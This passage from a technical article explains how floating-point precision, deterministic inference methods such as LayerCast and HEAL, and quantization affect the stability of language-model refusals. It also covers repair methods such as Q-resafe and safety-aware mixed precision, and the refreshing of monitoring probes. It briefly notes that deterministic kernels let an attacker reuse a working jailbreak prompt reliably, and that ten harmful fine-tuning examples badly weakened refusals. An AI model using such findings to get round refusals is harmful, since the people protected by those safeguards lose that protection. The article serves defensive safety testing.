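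LayerCast also can't restore information that the stored weights have lost. If a developer has rounded a model's weights to 4 bits and its refusals have weakened, float32 arithmetic will reproduce the weakened model's behavior more faithfully.

Du and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of higher precision in much less time by recomputing only the output layer in float32, and only when the top two logits were less than 0.001 apart, which happened at about 1 percent of steps. Float32 can separate logits that are tied in bfloat16, so two runs with nearly the same activations then usually produce the same ranking. Correcting only the top two logits worked as well as correcting those for the whole vocabulary.

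The method added less than 4 percent to response time on an NVIDIA A10G. The share of prompts with identical bfloat16 and float16 replies rose most for Llama-3.2-3B, by 36 percentage points, and for TinyLlama on mathematics problems, by 22. It rose by 8 to 10 points for two other models, by 3 for Qwen2.5-3B, and not at all for the Qwen models with unstable float16 values.

The method also could not fix every TinyLlama reply. Of the 59 prompts on which the two formats disagreed, 29 had a margin above the threshold at the point of disagreement, because the error had built up earlier in the network. Recomputing the output layer at every step did not help (60 percent agreement, compared with 63) and took about 2.5 times as long. The gain disappeared at a batch size of 8, which makes the method unsuitable for most busy servers. It almost disappeared when the model used FP8 throughout.

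### HEAL

Zhu and colleagues' method, HEAL, targets the error that arises when a kernel converts its results back to 16 bits. It keeps the main activations in float32 between layers and represents each input to a matrix multiplication as two float16 numbers. For example, float16 rounds 1.0003 to 1. HEAL keeps the 1 and stores the missing 0.0003 separately, multiplied by 1,024 to make it easier to represent. The chip multiplies both parts by the weights using its fast 16-bit units, then scales the second result back down and adds it to the first.

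For attention, HEAL stores the saved results for earlier tokens as 16-bit integers. They use nearly the same memory as bfloat16 numbers but are usually more accurate, because each small group of integers has its own scale factor.

The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on Zhu and colleagues' 4,500 questions, again compared with a float32 reference run. The times are for the H100.

| Method | Changed answers | Time per token |
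|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8.03% | 41.7 ms |
| HEAL, simplest version | 1.36% | 47.5 ms |
| HEAL with more accurate attention | 0.92% | 53.7 ms |
| Full HEAL | 0.07% | 91.7 ms |
| LayerCast with TF32 | 2.11% | 114.8 ms |
| LayerCast with float32 | 0.01% | 546.5 ms |

The simplest version of HEAL prevented five-sixths of the changes in answers and took 14 percent longer. Full HEAL reduced the changes to about three answers in 4,500 but more than doubled the time. Across the five models tested, 0.06 to 0.10 percent of answers still changed under full HEAL, which typically took 70 to 120 percent longer per token than bfloat16.

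HEAL does not guarantee identical text, and an extremely close tie between tokens can still change the answer. It also depends on activations staying within float16's range. The largest value that Zhu and colleagues saw was below 1,024, and HEAL can rescale the few parts of a model where larger values are likely. The five models tested did not include Gemma-3-4B, which overflowed in Khatri's float16 runs and would be a harder test. The tests also did not include refusals, although a refusal that depends on a close choice between tokens should become more stable in the same way.

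### Repeatable mistakes

None of these methods makes a model more accurate or safer. Du and colleagues write that "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong". In Xin and colleagues' tests, SGLang's deterministic mode gave the 30-billion-parameter model the same answers to 1,319 mathematics problems at every level of load, and 84 of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy was 93.6 percent, about the same as in the standard mode.

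A smaller spread between repeated runs isn't evidence that a model refuses harmful requests more reliably. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99 times out of 100 under greedy decoding, and the one failure occurs at an unusual batch size. With batch-invariant kernels, the model will either always refuse the request or always answer it. If it always answers, an attacker who finds the prompt can reuse it reliably and pass it on to others. However, a failure that happens every time is also easier for the developer to find and to confirm as fixed.

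### Repairing a quantized model

Other methods are meant to preserve a model's safety behaviour without reproducing its exact numbers. Chen and colleagues designed Q-resafe to repair a model after quantization. It uses the original model to help build safety examples, then trains the quantized model on them by direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred reply more probable relative to a rejected one. To protect the model's other abilities, it updates only the weights that matter most for safety.

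Chen and colleagues report that Q-resafe restores safety to about the level of the original model. Each quantized version needs its own round of training. In their audit, ten harmful examples were enough to damage refusals badly, so the developer has to check the training data carefully. The repaired model has new weights, so it needs its own refusal test, and old activation probes may no longer work well on it.

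Al Hakim and colleagues avoid retraining by leaving the most important weights in 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4. They rank each weight partly by

safety score = I_safe − β × I_gen

I_safe measures how sensitive the model's error on a set of harmful requests is to that weight, and I_gen does the same for general instructions. Both are averages of squared gradients, and β sets how much I_gen counts. If β is 1, a weight with an I_safe of 0.9 and an I_gen of 0.2 scores 0.7, while one with the same I_safe and an I_gen of 1.5 scores −0.6. The method adds a similar score for social bias before the final ranking.

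Kaya's approximation for the effect of rounding, Σ gᵢEᵢ, helps explain why this could work. If the rounding errors have random signs and a typical size σ, the typical shift in compliance is

σ × √(Σ gᵢ²)

Keeping the weights with the largest squared gradients unrounded therefore removes the largest terms from the sum. If those weights account for 36 percent of the sum, the typical shift falls by 20 percent. But the safety score also subtracts general sensitivity, so a weight that matters for both refusals and ordinary language can score too low to be kept unrounded, and rounding it could still weaken refusals.

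The extra memory is modest. If 5 percent of the weights stay in 16 bits, the average rises from 4 to 4.6 bits per weight, plus the memory needed to record which weights they are. Al Hakim and colleagues report that the method reduces the loss of safety and fairness. They compute the score with harmful requests from AdvBench, an English dataset, but their largest safety losses were in Korean and Arabic. A developer should therefore check the result in every language the model serves.

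Monitors need a separate fix. One option is Bakker and Louizos's probes, which compare each prompt's activations with those of fixed example prompts. An operator has to run the examples through each new version of the model to update the reference activations, which takes little computing time.

### Testing the version that users get

A developer that runs the safety tests on the quantized model itself doesn't have to argue that a bfloat16 result carries over. This is easiest when the developer releases the low-precision version, because customers can then use exactly the same weights. Alibaba's Qwen team releases low-precision versions of some models, including a 4-bit Qwen3-8B and an FP8 version of a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, both of which are on vLLM's list of models tested with batch invariance. NVIDIA offers a mixed 8-bit and 4-bit release of the 120-billion-parameter model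 that Sandha and colleagues fine-tuned. An official release doesn't prove that the developer ran the safety tests on that version, so the safety report still has to state which format the developer tested.

A developer can also prepare a model for low precision with quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights before each calculation but applies corrections to a more precise copy. If the available values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.034 is rounded to 0.03. If 0.04 would work better, repeated corrections can push the precise copy past 0.035, and the rounded weight becomes 0.04. Training thus finds weights that work well after rounding.

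Such training preserves a model's refusals only if its data and goals are suited to preserving them. In Chen and colleagues' audit, 4-bit versions of Llama-2 trained on ten harmless conversations were much easier to attack than the original. Testing the finished 4-bit model, rather than the original, would reveal the problem.

Even with the same weights, a customer can choose a different cache format, engine or way of setting activation scales, and the batch size will keep changing. The developer should therefore run the test prompts through a server set up like the live one, under realistic load, and repeat the test after any major change.

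Estimating a refusal rate from a sample of replies usually takes much less computing than making every reply reproducible. A test with 1,000 replies of 500 tokens each requires 500,000 tokens. If a service generates a billion tokens a day, a method that adds 10 percent to the computing time uses as much computing as generating another 100 million tokens every day. That may be worthwhile for a service that must be able to reproduce any individual reply exactly.
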